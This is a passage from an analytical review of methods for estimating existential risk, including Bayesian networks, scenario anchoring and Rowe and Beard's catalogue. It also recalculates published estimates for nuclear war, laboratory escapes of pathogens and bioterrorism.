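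The method can require a large number of probabilities. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of eight, and a node with ten needs 1,024. The network also cannot contain loops, so to represent a war that causes a famine that causes another war, the modeller has to add separate nodes for successive periods, which makes the network even larger.

A Bayesian network's structure also doesn't compensate for poor inputs. If the probability of war in the example is 2% instead of 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.6% to 1.5%. The best precedent Beard and colleagues offer is a model of catastrophic flooding in China by Li and colleagues. According to Rowe and Beard, Li and colleagues took their priors from experts or from other models. Floods recur, so a modeller can check such a network against actual floods. As of 2020, Beard and colleagues knew of no Bayesian network applied directly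 to existential risk.

### Scans, scenarios and possible worlds

A modeller still needs to know which causes to include. An environmental scan is a systematic search for developments that could affect some question ("environmental" refers to the problem's surroundings, not to nature). *A methodology for organizing and quantifying the results of environmental scanning exercises* (2008) describes Tonn's version. The assessor first builds a simple model of the system, then searches for "leads", developments that affect one or more of its components. The assessor rates each lead's impact on a numerical scale for each period of interest and gives lower and upper probabilities for each rating.

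Tonn and Stiefel had already used a scan in *The Race for Evolutionary Success* (2012), which is about whether humans can prevent a mass extinction of species. Their model contains seven factors that threaten species, such as energy use and land development, and seven pathways to extinction, such as habitat loss and failure to adapt. The leads include the growth of cities and the spread of a network connecting more than 600 ecologically minded villages. The growth of cities could leave more land for wildlife, but it depends on food and energy from elsewhere.

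A scan this broad can turn up influences that a list of hazards would miss. But it is hard to say which probability a network of villages should change, or by how much, and the article discusses its leads in prose. Quantifying them all would be laborious, because 50 leads, 14 components and three periods could produce up to 2,100 impacts, each needing a lower and an upper probability. Rowe and Beard classify environmental scanning as purely qualitative, which describes the 2012 scan well enough but not the method published in 2008.

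Scenario anchoring starts with human extinction and works backwards to how it could have happened. *The Race for Evolutionary Success* summarises one such scenario, by Tonn and Donald MacGregor. A series of global catastrophes sharply reduces the population. The rich retreat to enclaves and destroy the infrastructure outside so that the poor cannot use it to threaten them. The people in the enclaves eventually become too old to have children, and their attempts at cloning fail. Resources outside continue to dwindle. After further natural disasters, the sea level falls and exposes rock that absorbs oxygen as it oxidises, until the last humans suffocate.

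The assessor then makes two judgements about the scenario, which Beard and colleagues describe as how indicative it is of all possible futures and how indicative it is of the futures in which humanity goes extinct. If these are read as shares, the estimate follows by division:

P(extinction) = share of all futures ÷ share of extinction futures

If scenarios of this sort make up 0.1% of all futures and 10% of the futures that end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 1%. The assessor repeats the exercise with new scenarios until they cover most of the ways humanity could die out. If the next scenario implies a probability of 4%, at least one of the four judgements must be wrong, so the method also checks whether the assessor's judgements are consistent.

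Beard and colleagues see an advantage in focusing on extinction itself instead of the processes that might lead to it. An assessor who has to explain how the last few people die may notice how hard that is to bring about. But a detailed story can seem more plausible than it should. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten happening is about 1 in 1,000, and the steps in this scenario are much less likely than 50%. *The Race for Evolutionary Success* calls the scenario a long chain of unlikely events.

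Rowe and Beard describe possible-worlds modelling as using a computer to aggregate the risks along different paths that lead to extinction scenarios. In outline, a program would generate many sequences of events, assign each a probability, and add up the probabilities of those in which humanity dies out.

Tonn and Stiefel call the method computationally intensive. Twenty events that may or may not happen can combine in more than a million ways, and thirty in more than a billion. A program could sample the possibilities instead of listing them all, but if extinction occurs in one world in a million, it would have to generate about 100 million worlds to find a hundred extinctions. Faster computers help with this, but they do not improve the probabilities people enter or reveal events nobody thought to include.

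### Nine criteria and no overall ranking

Tonn and Stiefel evaluated the methods against nine criteria. The first two are how much work the assessors have to do and how much effort it takes to implement the method. Two more are whether the method can model human extinction and whether it can incorporate scientific estimates of the events that contribute to it. Another is the transparency of the inputs and outputs. Three others are whether academics accept the method, whether policymakers find the results credible and useful, and how difficult the method is to explain to non-experts. The last is the method's accuracy in other contexts.

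According to Rowe and Beard, every method had strengths and weaknesses, and Tonn and Stiefel gave no overall ranking. This is unsurprising because the criteria conflict. Simple elicitation needs the least effort but reveals the least about its inputs. A Bayesian network shows every input and can incorporate scientific estimates, but assessors may need to supply hundreds of numbers. Ranking the two would require deciding how much extra work the added transparency is worth.

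Only one of the nine criteria concerns whether a method gives correct answers, and it relies on the method's performance on other problems, which may not carry over to extinction risk. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain their own opinions are. Trainers can test that skill on questions with known answers, but assessors get no feedback on their estimates of the probability of extinction over a thousand years.

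The criteria about reactions are also hard to apply consistently. In 2018, Rowe and Beard wrote that policymakers put less trust in one person's judgement, depending on that person's perceived authority. In 2020, Beard and colleagues wrote that the media and policymakers can receive such judgements well, especially from a famous academic, though scientists find them less credible. Both remarks may be true of different audiences, but a single credibility score would hide the difference. A high score might also reflect the assessor's reputation more than the method.

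### Putting every result before a panel

Tonn and Stiefel recommended that researchers apply all the methods and give the results to a panel of experts "to reflect upon before they are asked for holistic assessments". The final estimate would still come from simple elicitation, but the experts would have much more information than Rees or Bostrom presented.

Rowe and Beard report the argument that scans and scenarios, which map the contributing causes, can complement methods that assign and aggregate probabilities. For example, a scan might suggest nodes for a Bayesian network, and a scenario might reveal a route to extinction that the network leaves out.

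Another, more general reason to use several methods is that if one fails, the others may still hold. Ord and colleagues make a similar case for using several safety arguments. But using several methods gives this protection only to the extent that they fail independently. If the same few people supply the holistic estimate, the probabilities in the network and the judgements about scenarios, an error in their shared view of nuclear war will affect all three. The panel might then mistake agreement between the methods for independent confirmation.

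Beard and colleagues object that giving everything to a panel would homogenise quite different perspectives, losing insight and introducing bias. Suppose three methods put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 7%, which is not close to any of the three estimates. The disagreement may be the most useful finding, since it shows that at least two of the methods rest on a bad assumption or measure something different. The panel could preserve this information by publishing the separate results beside its own. Bias is harder to prevent, because seeing a figure of 20% may raise the experts' own estimates. Asking them both before and after they see the results would at least show how much their answers changed.

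The more practical objection is that running seven methods and then convening a panel would take far more time and expertise than most small research groups have. Beard and colleagues worry that such a standard would discourage people from attempting empirical work at all. The record up to 2020 gives them some support. They judged that nobody had yet implemented the whole-evidence approach, evidential reasoning or scenario anchoring well in studies of existential risk, although all three require little more than setting out one's assumptions and reasoning clearly. If researchers were not doing even that, they were unlikely to adopt a programme that required every method at once.

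Rowe and Beard add that the proposal doesn't account for the purpose of the estimate. Someone deciding which of two hazards to work on may need to know only which is more probable, while an insurer needs an accurate figure. Groups trying to coordinate their work may just need a number they can all accept. The choice of method also depends on the hazard. The historical record is very useful for natural events whose frequency is easy to determine, but may be worse than useless for new technologies. A panel that received all the results together might apply a method's result in a setting where it doesn't make sense. Rowe and Beard would instead have researchers choose a cluster of methods that have worked for the hazard in question and suit the estimate's purpose.

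This advice is more workable, but it is less useful for estimating the total risk of extinction, which was Tonn and Stiefel's subject. No method has a record of estimating that risk successfully, and the total includes natural and human-made hazards that call for different methods. Someone would still have to combine the resulting estimates, and a panel is one way to do that.

Tonn and Stiefel had a use in mind for the result. Their 2014 paper, *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, asked what society should do if one or more methods put the risk above an acceptable threshold. It set out six levels of action, from doing nothing to an extreme war footing in which economies are organised around reducing the risk, and considered which level would suit various patterns of lower and upper probabilities over a thousand years. A range can be enough for this purpose. The whole range of 22% to 61%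 in the worked example is above a threshold of 10%, so nobody would need a more exact number to conclude that the risk was too high. A threshold of 30% falls inside the range, so the decision would depend on how much weight people give to the chance that the risk is above it.

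## Rowe and Beard's catalogue and proposed ranking of evidence, 2018

Rowe and Beard collected published estimates of existential risk, whereas Tonn and Stiefel compared methods in principle. An appendix to their working paper, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, lists each estimate with its source and describes the method behind it. The list appears to be the first of its kind. Rowe and Beard also proposed a ranking of evidence and a way to report how much confidence an estimate deserves.

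### Where they looked

Rowe and Beard started from three lists: "Resources on Existential Risk", which the security expert Bruce Schneier compiled in 2015; the bibliography of Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015); and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated collection of publications on the subject. They then followed the citations in the works they found and consulted colleagues at their own centre and elsewhere.

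This is a reasonable way to find estimates that people in the field already discuss, but it can easily miss those from other fields. The 178-entry bibliography in Pamlin and Armstrong's report favours general works because the literature on single hazards is too large to catalogue. According to the accompanying notes, researchers who study environmental risks rarely use the term "existential risk". A volcanologist could therefore publish a relevant eruption rate that this search would miss.

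Seven of the estimates appeared after 2015, too late for Schneier's list or the bibliography, so they must have come from the database, citations or colleagues. Four of the seven are about climate change. The catalogue may partly reflect what a small group happened to be reading.

Rowe and Beard give no rules for what to include, and some omissions are surprising. The bibliography lists Kent's paper on colliders and John Leslie's book on human extinction, but the appendix has no heading for physics experiments or for total risk, so it leaves out the collider bounds and Leslie's 30% estimate. Rees's odds appear only in the main text.

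### Thirty-two entries

The appendix has 32 entries under 11 headings, and ten of them come from Pamlin and Armstrong. This table sorts the other 22 according to Rowe and Beard's descriptions of their methods:

| Hazard | Pamlin and Armstrong | Expert survey | One person's judgement | Past records | Model | Records plus judgement or a model | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
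| Climate change | 1 | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | – | 7 |
| Nuclear war | 1 | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Pandemics | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | 2 | – | 4 |
| Asteroid impact | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 4 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 | 3 | – | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 | – | – | 2 | – | – | – | 3 |
| Bioweapons | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| Ecological catastrophe, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, unknown risks (one each) | 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 4 |
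| Total | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 32 |

Another reader might move a few entries to different columns, but not the ten in the first column. Pamlin and Armstrong are the only source for four of the hazards.

The catalogue also contains fewer independent estimates than entries, because some entries rely on the same sources. Four of the five entries on nuclear war either come from or draw on a 2008 paper by the engineer Martin Hellman. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey has its own entry under artificial intelligence, and Pamlin and Armstrong cite it for four of their hazards.

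Several entries don't give the probability of an existential catastrophe. One is a 5% chance that global warming will stay below 2°C by 2100. Another is NASA's figure of 1 in 63,000 for a collision with the asteroid 2013 TV135, which would release about 60 times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever detonated. By comparison, an asteroid 5 km across would release a hundred thousand times as much energy as that bomb, according to the executive summary of Pamlin and Armstrong's report. The climate section also includes the Stern Review's assumption about extinction, which has nothing to do with climate. Rowe and Beard warn under several headings that only a small share of the events would be existential, but anyone who copies a number from the list could easily leave out the warning.

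### Two thresholds and missing steps

Pamlin and Armstrong gave most of their hazards two probabilities, as they did for nuclear war. An "infinite impact" is extinction or a collapse without recovery, and an "infinite threshold" is an event that could start a chain leading to an infinite impact. For a global pandemic in the next 100 years, they put the threshold at 5% and the impact at 0.0001%. For an asteroid, the figures are 0.01% and 0.00013%. For artificial intelligence, both are 0–10%.

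The implied chance that a triggering event leads to the worst outcome is 1 in 50,000 for a pandemic, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and about 1 in 77 for an asteroid. Pamlin and Armstrong explain that a pandemic leaves infrastructure and ecosystems intact, which makes recovery easier. That is a good reason for the pandemic ratio to be lower than the nuclear war ratio, but it doesn't explain a fiftyfold difference.

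The threshold is vague. Pamlin and Armstrong refer to two billion deaths when discussing pandemics, but to two billion people suffering when discussing ecological collapse. They also note that about two billion people already live in poverty. The estimates also cover different time spans. Extreme climate change has the same 5% threshold figure as nuclear war, but over 200 years, or about 2.5% per century.

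Rowe and Beard label all ten figures as expert opinion, and point to a literature review and two workshops held in January 2014. But according to the executive summary of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, the workshops discussed which risks to include. Participants removed none and added one, global system collapse, which never received a probability. The agenda for the Oxford workshop has two one-hour sessions on "probabilities and impacts", and includes the question of who could provide an estimate. The agenda for the three-hour London workshop, at the insurer Munich Re, has no item on probabilities. Pamlin and Armstrong don't publish individual participants' estimates, so readers can't tell whether the workshops contributed to the numbers.

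The literature is not much easier to trace. Pamlin and Armstrong describe their figures as an attempt to collect existing estimates, and their endnotes list sources for most hazards, but they do not explain which number came from which source or how they combined sources that disagreed. The note on supervolcanoes is blank. Because of a misprint, the nuclear section cites the wrong note, so Rowe and Beard credit the 5% chance of nuclear war to two websites that Pamlin and Armstrong had cited for their work on pandemics.

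Pamlin and Armstrong cite Sandberg and Bostrom's survey for AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, so a reader can check some of their figures against it. Their range for AI includes the survey's median of 5% for extinction. Their figures for infinite impact from nanotechnology and synthetic biology, both 0.01%, are 500 and 200 times lower than the survey's medians for nanotechnology weapons and engineered pandemics. Infinite impact includes more outcomes than extinction, so the difference in definition can't explain the lower figures. The survey is also their only source for unknown risks, though it has no question about them. Their lower figures may well be more accurate than the survey's, but a reader can't judge without knowing the reasoning behind them.

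The executive summary calls the figures "placeholder estimates", to be refined later through expert elicitation, fault trees and simulations. Pamlin and Armstrong suspected that global risks attracted little interest partly because nobody had put numbers on them, and they hoped rough estimates would start a discussion. Yet they wrote that a sound approach to risk requires organisations to begin including the estimates in strategic assessments.

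### What an estimate is for

Rowe and Beard name three uses of an estimate: prediction, which needs the most accuracy; prioritisation, which needs only the right order; and coordination, which needs agreement on a number or perhaps just on an upper limit.

Pamlin and Armstrong's figures are best suited to coordination. They are too uncertain for prioritisation. Pamlin and Armstrong warn that some could change by orders of magnitude, and their range for AI runs from zero to above every other figure they give, so AI could rank first or last.

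A related distinction is whether people use an estimate in context, to decide how to spend resources on reducing a risk, or out of context, as with the Stern Review's discount rate. Another easily misapplied number is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's assumption that 1 in 10,000 pandemics arising from certain laboratory research would cause an existential catastrophe. They chose a low figure to show that biosecurity deserved more attention even if the risk was small, so using it to argue for spending less on biosecurity would be misleading. Rowe and Beard therefore ask authors to state what their estimates are for.

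The form of an estimate also matters. A single number is necessary for comparing costs and benefits, but it can make people overconfident. A semi-quantified statement gives a range, or a word with a defined range. For instance, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability of 0–10%. A qualitative statement might map the causes of a catastrophe, or rank hazards by their worst outcome. Such a ranking leaves out how probable each hazard is and can't distinguish between two hazards that could both cause extinction.

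Rowe and Beard observe that policymakers and journalists often turn a range into a single number by taking the middle or one end. Others may take a wide range as a sign that the experts know too little to be worth listening to. One entry in the appendix puts the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. Rowe and Beard argue that the high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention. This seems right when a risk stays high after a lot of research. But an upper end can also be high because hardly anyone has studied the risk, so ranking hazards by their upper ends would favour the least studied ones.

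### A hierarchy of evidence

Rowe and Beard complain that scholars of existential risk often use weak estimates when better ones are available. They propose ranking estimates by how arbitrary the process behind them is. Their description implies roughly this order, from best to worst:

1. Frequencies of observed events
2. Judgements that rest on substantial evidence and follow a clear method
3. The combined opinions of several experts, preferably from structured elicitation
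4. A single expert's estimate
5. An intuitive guess

Rowe and Beard call their ranking a sketch, and it leaves gaps. It has no separate level for models, although they account for six of the catalogue's 32 entries. Rowe and Beard also note that discussion can push a whole group towards its most extreme members, so combining opinions doesn't always help.

The idea comes from medicine, where rankings usually put randomised trials above observational studies and expert opinion near the bottom. Randomised trials deserve their high rank because assigning treatment by chance tends to balance the groups, even on factors that nobody measured. Historical frequencies don't have this safeguard, and they describe what happened under past conditions, which may not resemble future ones.

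Suppose that a new kind of laboratory work has a true accident rate of 1% a year. The only records come from older, safer work, which had 20 accidents in 10,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. This figure is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12% to 0.31%, but it is five times too low for the new work. More records of the older work would narrow the interval without correcting this error. An expert who understands how the new work differs and guesses between 0.5% and 2% will be less precise but closer to the true rate.

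Nuclear war is an even clearer case. No war since 1945 has involved a nuclear exchange, so the observed frequency is zero. A literal reading of the hierarchy would rank this zero above any expert's judgement, though hardly anyone believes the risk is zero.

Experts should still not be free to dismiss the record, because people often believe that their own case is special, and a frequency is a useful check on them. Rowe and Beard recognise elsewhere in the paper that extrapolation works only while the conditions behind the data still hold. The hierarchy would be much safer if it included that test. Reviewers using GRADE, a rating system widely used in medicine, apply a similar test, marking down even a randomised trial if its patients or treatments differ too much from those in question.

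The hierarchy is also difficult to apply to estimates that combine different kinds of evidence. Only four entries in the appendix rest on past records alone, and they give frequencies for influenza pandemics, large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. An estimate of extinction risk also needs the probability that such an event would cause extinction, which will probably come from a lower level of the hierarchy. It would make more sense to grade each step separately than to give the whole estimate the grade of its best part.

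### Reporting confidence separately

Rowe and Beard also want authors to state their confidence in an estimate alongside the probability, as the IPCC does. In 2013, for example, the IPCC judged with "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. "Likely" means a probability of 66–100%, and "medium confidence" reflects how much evidence the authors had and how much experts agreed about it.

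The two can vary independently. Suppose one hazard has a 1% probability based on long records. Another also has a 1% probability, but only because the evidence makes 0.1% and 1.9% equally likely to be the true figure. Someone who had to act today might treat both hazards alike, but someone with money for research should probably spend it on the second, because finding out which figure is right could change the decision.

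The lowest of the IPCC's verbal categories for probability, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. Eight of Pamlin and Armstrong's nine figures for infinite impact fall within it, even though the largest of the eight is more than 3,000 times the smallest. Estimates of existential risk would therefore need either finer categories or numbers alongside the statement of confidence.

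Rowe and Beard hope that measuring confidence partly by agreement will encourage experts to seek more agreement. The practice is riskier in a field this small, because experts who have read the same few papers may agree without having much evidence. For example, Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI and the survey's 5% might seem to support each other, but Pamlin and Armstrong list only two sources for the range, the survey and a blog post with its comments.

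Pamlin and Armstrong had already tried a similar approach that avoids this problem. They rated each hazard on how well people understand the sequence of events leading to an infinite impact, how much data is available, and what kind of probability estimates exist, from none at all to calculations with small uncertainty. They considered the sequence reasonably well understood for asteroids, and said that the least is known about AI. Separate ratings are more informative than a single level of confidence, because they show whether an estimate is weak for lack of data or because nobody knows how the catastrophe would unfold.

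## Recalculating the model-based estimates in the catalogue

Rowe and Beard rank observed frequencies above expert opinion, but many of the most objective-looking estimates in their catalogue combine the two. These estimates multiply a count of past events, such as crises or laboratory infections, by probabilities for steps that have never happened. Beard and colleagues call such calculations toy models. They are deliberately simple, often a short chain of probabilities, so anyone can redo them and see how much of the answer comes from records and how much from judgement.

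### One crisis in fifty years

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated the yearly chance that a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis would end in full-scale nuclear war. Hellman's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a handout for students, explains the four inputs:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could trigger a crisis over Cuba | 3 times in 50 years, or 6% a year | A count, though Hellman chose what to include |
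| The trigger produces a major crisis | 1/3 | A count: one of the three did |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Opinions of people involved in 1962, adjusted by Hellman |
| That use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Opinion |

The low values give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, and the high values give 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. The risk is therefore 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 2% to 39% over a century.

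The three triggers were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, which led to the 1962 crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to reimpose a naval blockade on Cuba; and the American missile defence system in Eastern Europe. The number of triggers does not affect the result. If Hellman had found six triggers and only one crisis, 6/50 × 1/6 would again have given 2% a year. The historical part of the model therefore rests on one crisis in 50 years, which is very little evidence. If crises occur at random at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman thought 1% or 4% were also defensible, and that neither would change his conclusion much.

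Rowe and Beard note that Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, apparently because he did not want to seem alarmist. Including them would triple his result, to between 0.06% and 1.5% a year, if they were counted as crises as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, but would not change it if they were counted as triggers that did not escalate. Beard and colleagues accuse Hellman of openly cherry-picking evidence, which seems harsh, because he restricted the model to Cuba to keep it simple and said that this made the result too low.

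In the handout, Hellman's remark about seeming alarmist concerns the last input, a factor of 10–50%. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. If he meant full-scale war, his odds already cover the last two steps, and the last input discounts the risk a second time. Hellman recognised this but kept the factor. Without it, the range would be 0.2% to 1% a year.

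Hellman instead adjusted the third input upward. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the odds of war were about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted both opinions because the Americans did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to use a figure above 1%, but it doesn't show how much higher the figure should be. Using Bundy's 1% would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002% a year. The published range is a lower bound only in the sense that it omits other routes to war.

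Opinions about how likely a crisis is to end in war have also changed, although the number of crises counted has not. The 2008 inputs imply that a crisis like the one in 1962 has a 1% to 25% chance of ending in full-scale war. Hellman (2022) put this chance above 10%. With one crisis every 50 years, that means a risk of more than 0.2% a year, which is more than ten times the bottom of the original range.

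### The 10% figure

The catalogue's next entry attributes a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next century to Hellman's *How risky is nuclear optimism?* (2011). Rowe and Beard say he based it on the lower bound from his 2008 paper, but the bottom of the 2008 range gives 2% a century. A risk of 10% a century is about 0.1% a year, which Vice identifies as the assumption behind Hellman's figure. That annual rate is five times the bottom of the 2008 range and a fifth of the top, which puts it in the middle on a logarithmic scale. The confusion may come from the term "lower bound", which Hellman applied to the whole range because the range covered only one cause of war.

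His own best guess was higher still. The 2008 paper, as quoted in *Brief Discussion of Asteroid & Nuclear Risk from paper by Hellman*, put the risk from all causes at about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. He reached the same annual figure differently in *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), a debate with the computer scientist Vinton Cerf. He rejected 10% a year as too high because about 60 years had passed without nuclear war, and 0.1% as too low because there had been so many near misses, which left 1%, give or take a factor of three.

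The 60 years without a war support Hellman's upper limit of 10% a year, because at that rate the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 0.2%. The chance would have been 55% at his estimate of 1% a year and 94% at his lower limit of 0.1%, so the record barely distinguishes between those two rates. The lower limit depends on how he interprets the near misses.

He expects about ten crises as serious as the Cuban one in 1,000 years, and a hundred lesser ones, such as the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. A risk of 1% a year corresponds to ten wars over the same period. If a quarter of the major crises led to war, the most that his 2008 inputs allow, they would cause two or three of the ten. Each lesser crisis would then need about a 7.5% chance of ending in full-scale war to account for the rest, unless accidents or other events caused some of those wars.

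### A fault tree for false alarms

Hellman's model contains a single path to war, but a fault tree can contain many. As with a Bayesian network, the modeller works backwards from the outcome. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, so the modeller multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough. If two independent events each have a 10% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

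Here is an invented example. A false alarm gets past every technical check once in ten years. Two nuclear powers are in a crisis 0.2% of the time. A leader who receives such an alarm launches with a probability of 10% during a crisis and 1% otherwise. There are two ways for a mistaken launch to happen:

- In a crisis: 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.002% a year
- At other times: 0.1 × 0.998 × 0.01 = 0.1% a year

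Nearly all the risk comes from calm periods, so the total depends heavily on the 1% figure, which nobody has ever been able to observe. If leaders would never launch in calm periods, the total would be about fifty times lower. The tree can still be useful without a known value for that figure, because it shows that a reliable rule against launching in calm periods would remove most of the risk in this example.

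*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) and its appendix use a fault tree to study how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire back. The false-alarm data cover 1977 to 1983, when there were 43 to 255 a year, according to Vice. The modellers had to decide which alarms leaders would take seriously. Under high tension, evidence of an attack from a single sensor system can be enough for a high-confidence warning, so the modellers treated an unresolved low-level alert during a crisis as a more serious one.

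The rate of crises comes from Hellman. It ranges from zero, in case such crises can no longer happen, to 6% a year, with 2% as the most likely value. The 2% is again based on the one crisis in 50 years. The 6% is Hellman's rate for triggers, used as if all three triggers had become crises.

Barrett and colleagues concluded with 90% confidence that the risk lies between 0.001% and 7% a year, which amounts to between 0.1% and 99.9% over a century. History provides some evidence against the top end, because a risk of 7% a year would have left only a 3% chance of avoiding war for 50 years. But this assumes that the risk was as high in the past as it is now.

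Hellman's range looks far more precise, since its top is only 25 times its bottom, compared with 7,000 times for the fault tree. Much of that precision comes from fixing the rate of crises at 2% and discounting Bundy's opinion. Beard and colleagues praise Barrett and Baum's work on nuclear war as good practice, and the fault tree's wide interval is one reason to agree. Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville later extended the tree to all the important scenarios between nuclear-armed states, but did not calculate an overall probability.

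Like most fault trees, the 2013 model assumes that events are independent, so it treats false alarms as occurring at random. But a crisis might produce more false alarms, for example because both sides move their forces, and make leaders more willing to believe them. A Bayesian network could represent that connection more easily than a fault tree.

### Two answers about laboratory escapes

The largest disagreement in the catalogue concerns experiments that make bird flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk by multiplying the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads widely. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did such experiments, used the same two steps in 2015 and found the risk negligible.

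Rowe and Beard record two sources for Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, reported four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases reported three infections in 634,500 hours of work. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 317 worker-years, or about 1% per worker per year. In simple models, the chance of wide spread after an infection is 5% to 60%. Multiplying the infection rates by this chance gives a risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

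The two infection rates are inconsistent. In a laboratory with ten full-time workers, 1% per worker means nearly 10% per laboratory, about fifty times the 0.2% in the other records. The small number of infections can't explain this gap. Even at the bottom of a 95% confidence interval for the rate per worker, about 0.2%, such a laboratory's risk would be four times the top of the interval for the other rate. Perhaps the average laboratory in the first set of records had few workers or was often idle, or some infections went unreported.

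Fouchier gave his results per worker, so this table uses the same unit for both:

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per worker-year | 10^-2 | below 10^-7 | 100,000 |
| Spread after an infection | 0.05 to 0.6 | 2.5 × 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-5 | 20,000 |
| Product | 5 × 10^-4 to 6 × 10^-3 | 2.5 × 10^-13 to 3 × 10^-12 | 2 billion |

Beard and colleagues describe the estimates as more than seven orders of magnitude apart. The gap is more than nine orders of magnitude per worker, and between seven and eight if both estimates are for a laboratory with ten workers. Fouchier seems to have had a laboratory of about that size in mind. He expected one infection in more than a million years and one case of onward transmission in more than 33 billion, and both waiting times follow from his rates if ten people work there. The fiftyfold difference between the two comparisons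 is the same as the difference between Lipsitch and Inglesby's two sets of records.

The estimates also concern different events. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of an infection that escapes control and spreads widely, while Fouchier calculated the chance of any onward transmission, even to one relative. The gap would be even wider if they had estimated the same event.

Fouchier objected that the historical records leave out the precautions in the laboratories that do this work, so he reduced the risk for one safeguard after another. Some reductions were based on data, such as a vaccine that is about 65% effective and so cuts the risk to 35%. For others, he admitted that the size of the improvement was unknown and assumed "at least a factor of 10". Lowering a risk by a factor of two billion takes about nine tenfold reductions, and multiplying them is valid only if the safeguards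 fail independently. But a worker who doesn't notice a leak in their protective equipment might also fail to report symptoms, go into quarantine or take antiviral drugs. The past infections also occurred in high-containment laboratories, so part of the reduction may count the same precautions twice.

Lipsitch and Inglesby published a reply in the same journal in 2015. No safety record could show that Fouchier was right, because a laboratory with ten workers would need about three million years without an infection to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-7 per worker-year. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed safety calculations also applies. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's analysis is badly wrong, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest per-worker figure is right, the risk is at least 5 × 10^-7 per worker-year, over 100,000 times his highest figure. He was right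 that a modern laboratory may be safer than the average of past ones, but the evidence supports a much smaller correction than he made.

### From a pandemic to an existential catastrophe

Neither of these estimates includes how often a pandemic would be existential. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie added that step in 2017. They started with a probability of 0.002% to 0.1% a year that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens causes a pandemic. They attributed this range to a 2015 report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, though Rowe and Beard could not find the numbers stated there. They then doubled the range to account for deliberate misuse, which was about as serious a risk as accidents according to the report, and multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

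The last step was to assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 causes an existential catastrophe, which makes the final risk 1.6 × 10^-8 to 8 × 10^-7 a year. The result changes in proportion to this assumption. With one in 100, the top of the range is 8 × 10^-5 a year, or about 0.8% a century. With one in a million, it is 8 × 10^-9 a year. Past pandemics can't show which figure is best, so even if better laboratory data made the first part of the calculation exact, the final answer could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

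They also cited the 2008 survey, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%. Spread evenly over the period, this is about 0.02% a year, roughly 300 to 14,000 times their own result. At the top of their range of pandemic frequencies, about one pandemic in 36 would have to cause extinction to match the survey's figure, and at the bottom, even extinction from every pandemic would not be enough. Some of the difference is legitimate, because the survey covered all engineered pandemics, including weapons.

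For biological and chemical terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that deaths follow a power law. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in deaths reduces the probability by the same factor. Rowe and Beard describe this factor as 0.5, but the published result requires 0.5 to be the exponent, so that a tenfold increase divides the probability by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. With one attack a year, and at least one death in each, the chance of more than five billion deaths is then:

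(5 × 10^9)^-0.5 = 1.4 × 10^-5

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 10% of attacks killing more than half of humanity would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction probability of 1.4 × 10^-6 a year. The estimate relies on extending a curve based on attacks that mostly killed few people, and small changes to the curve alter it greatly. For example, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the estimate to about a ninth.

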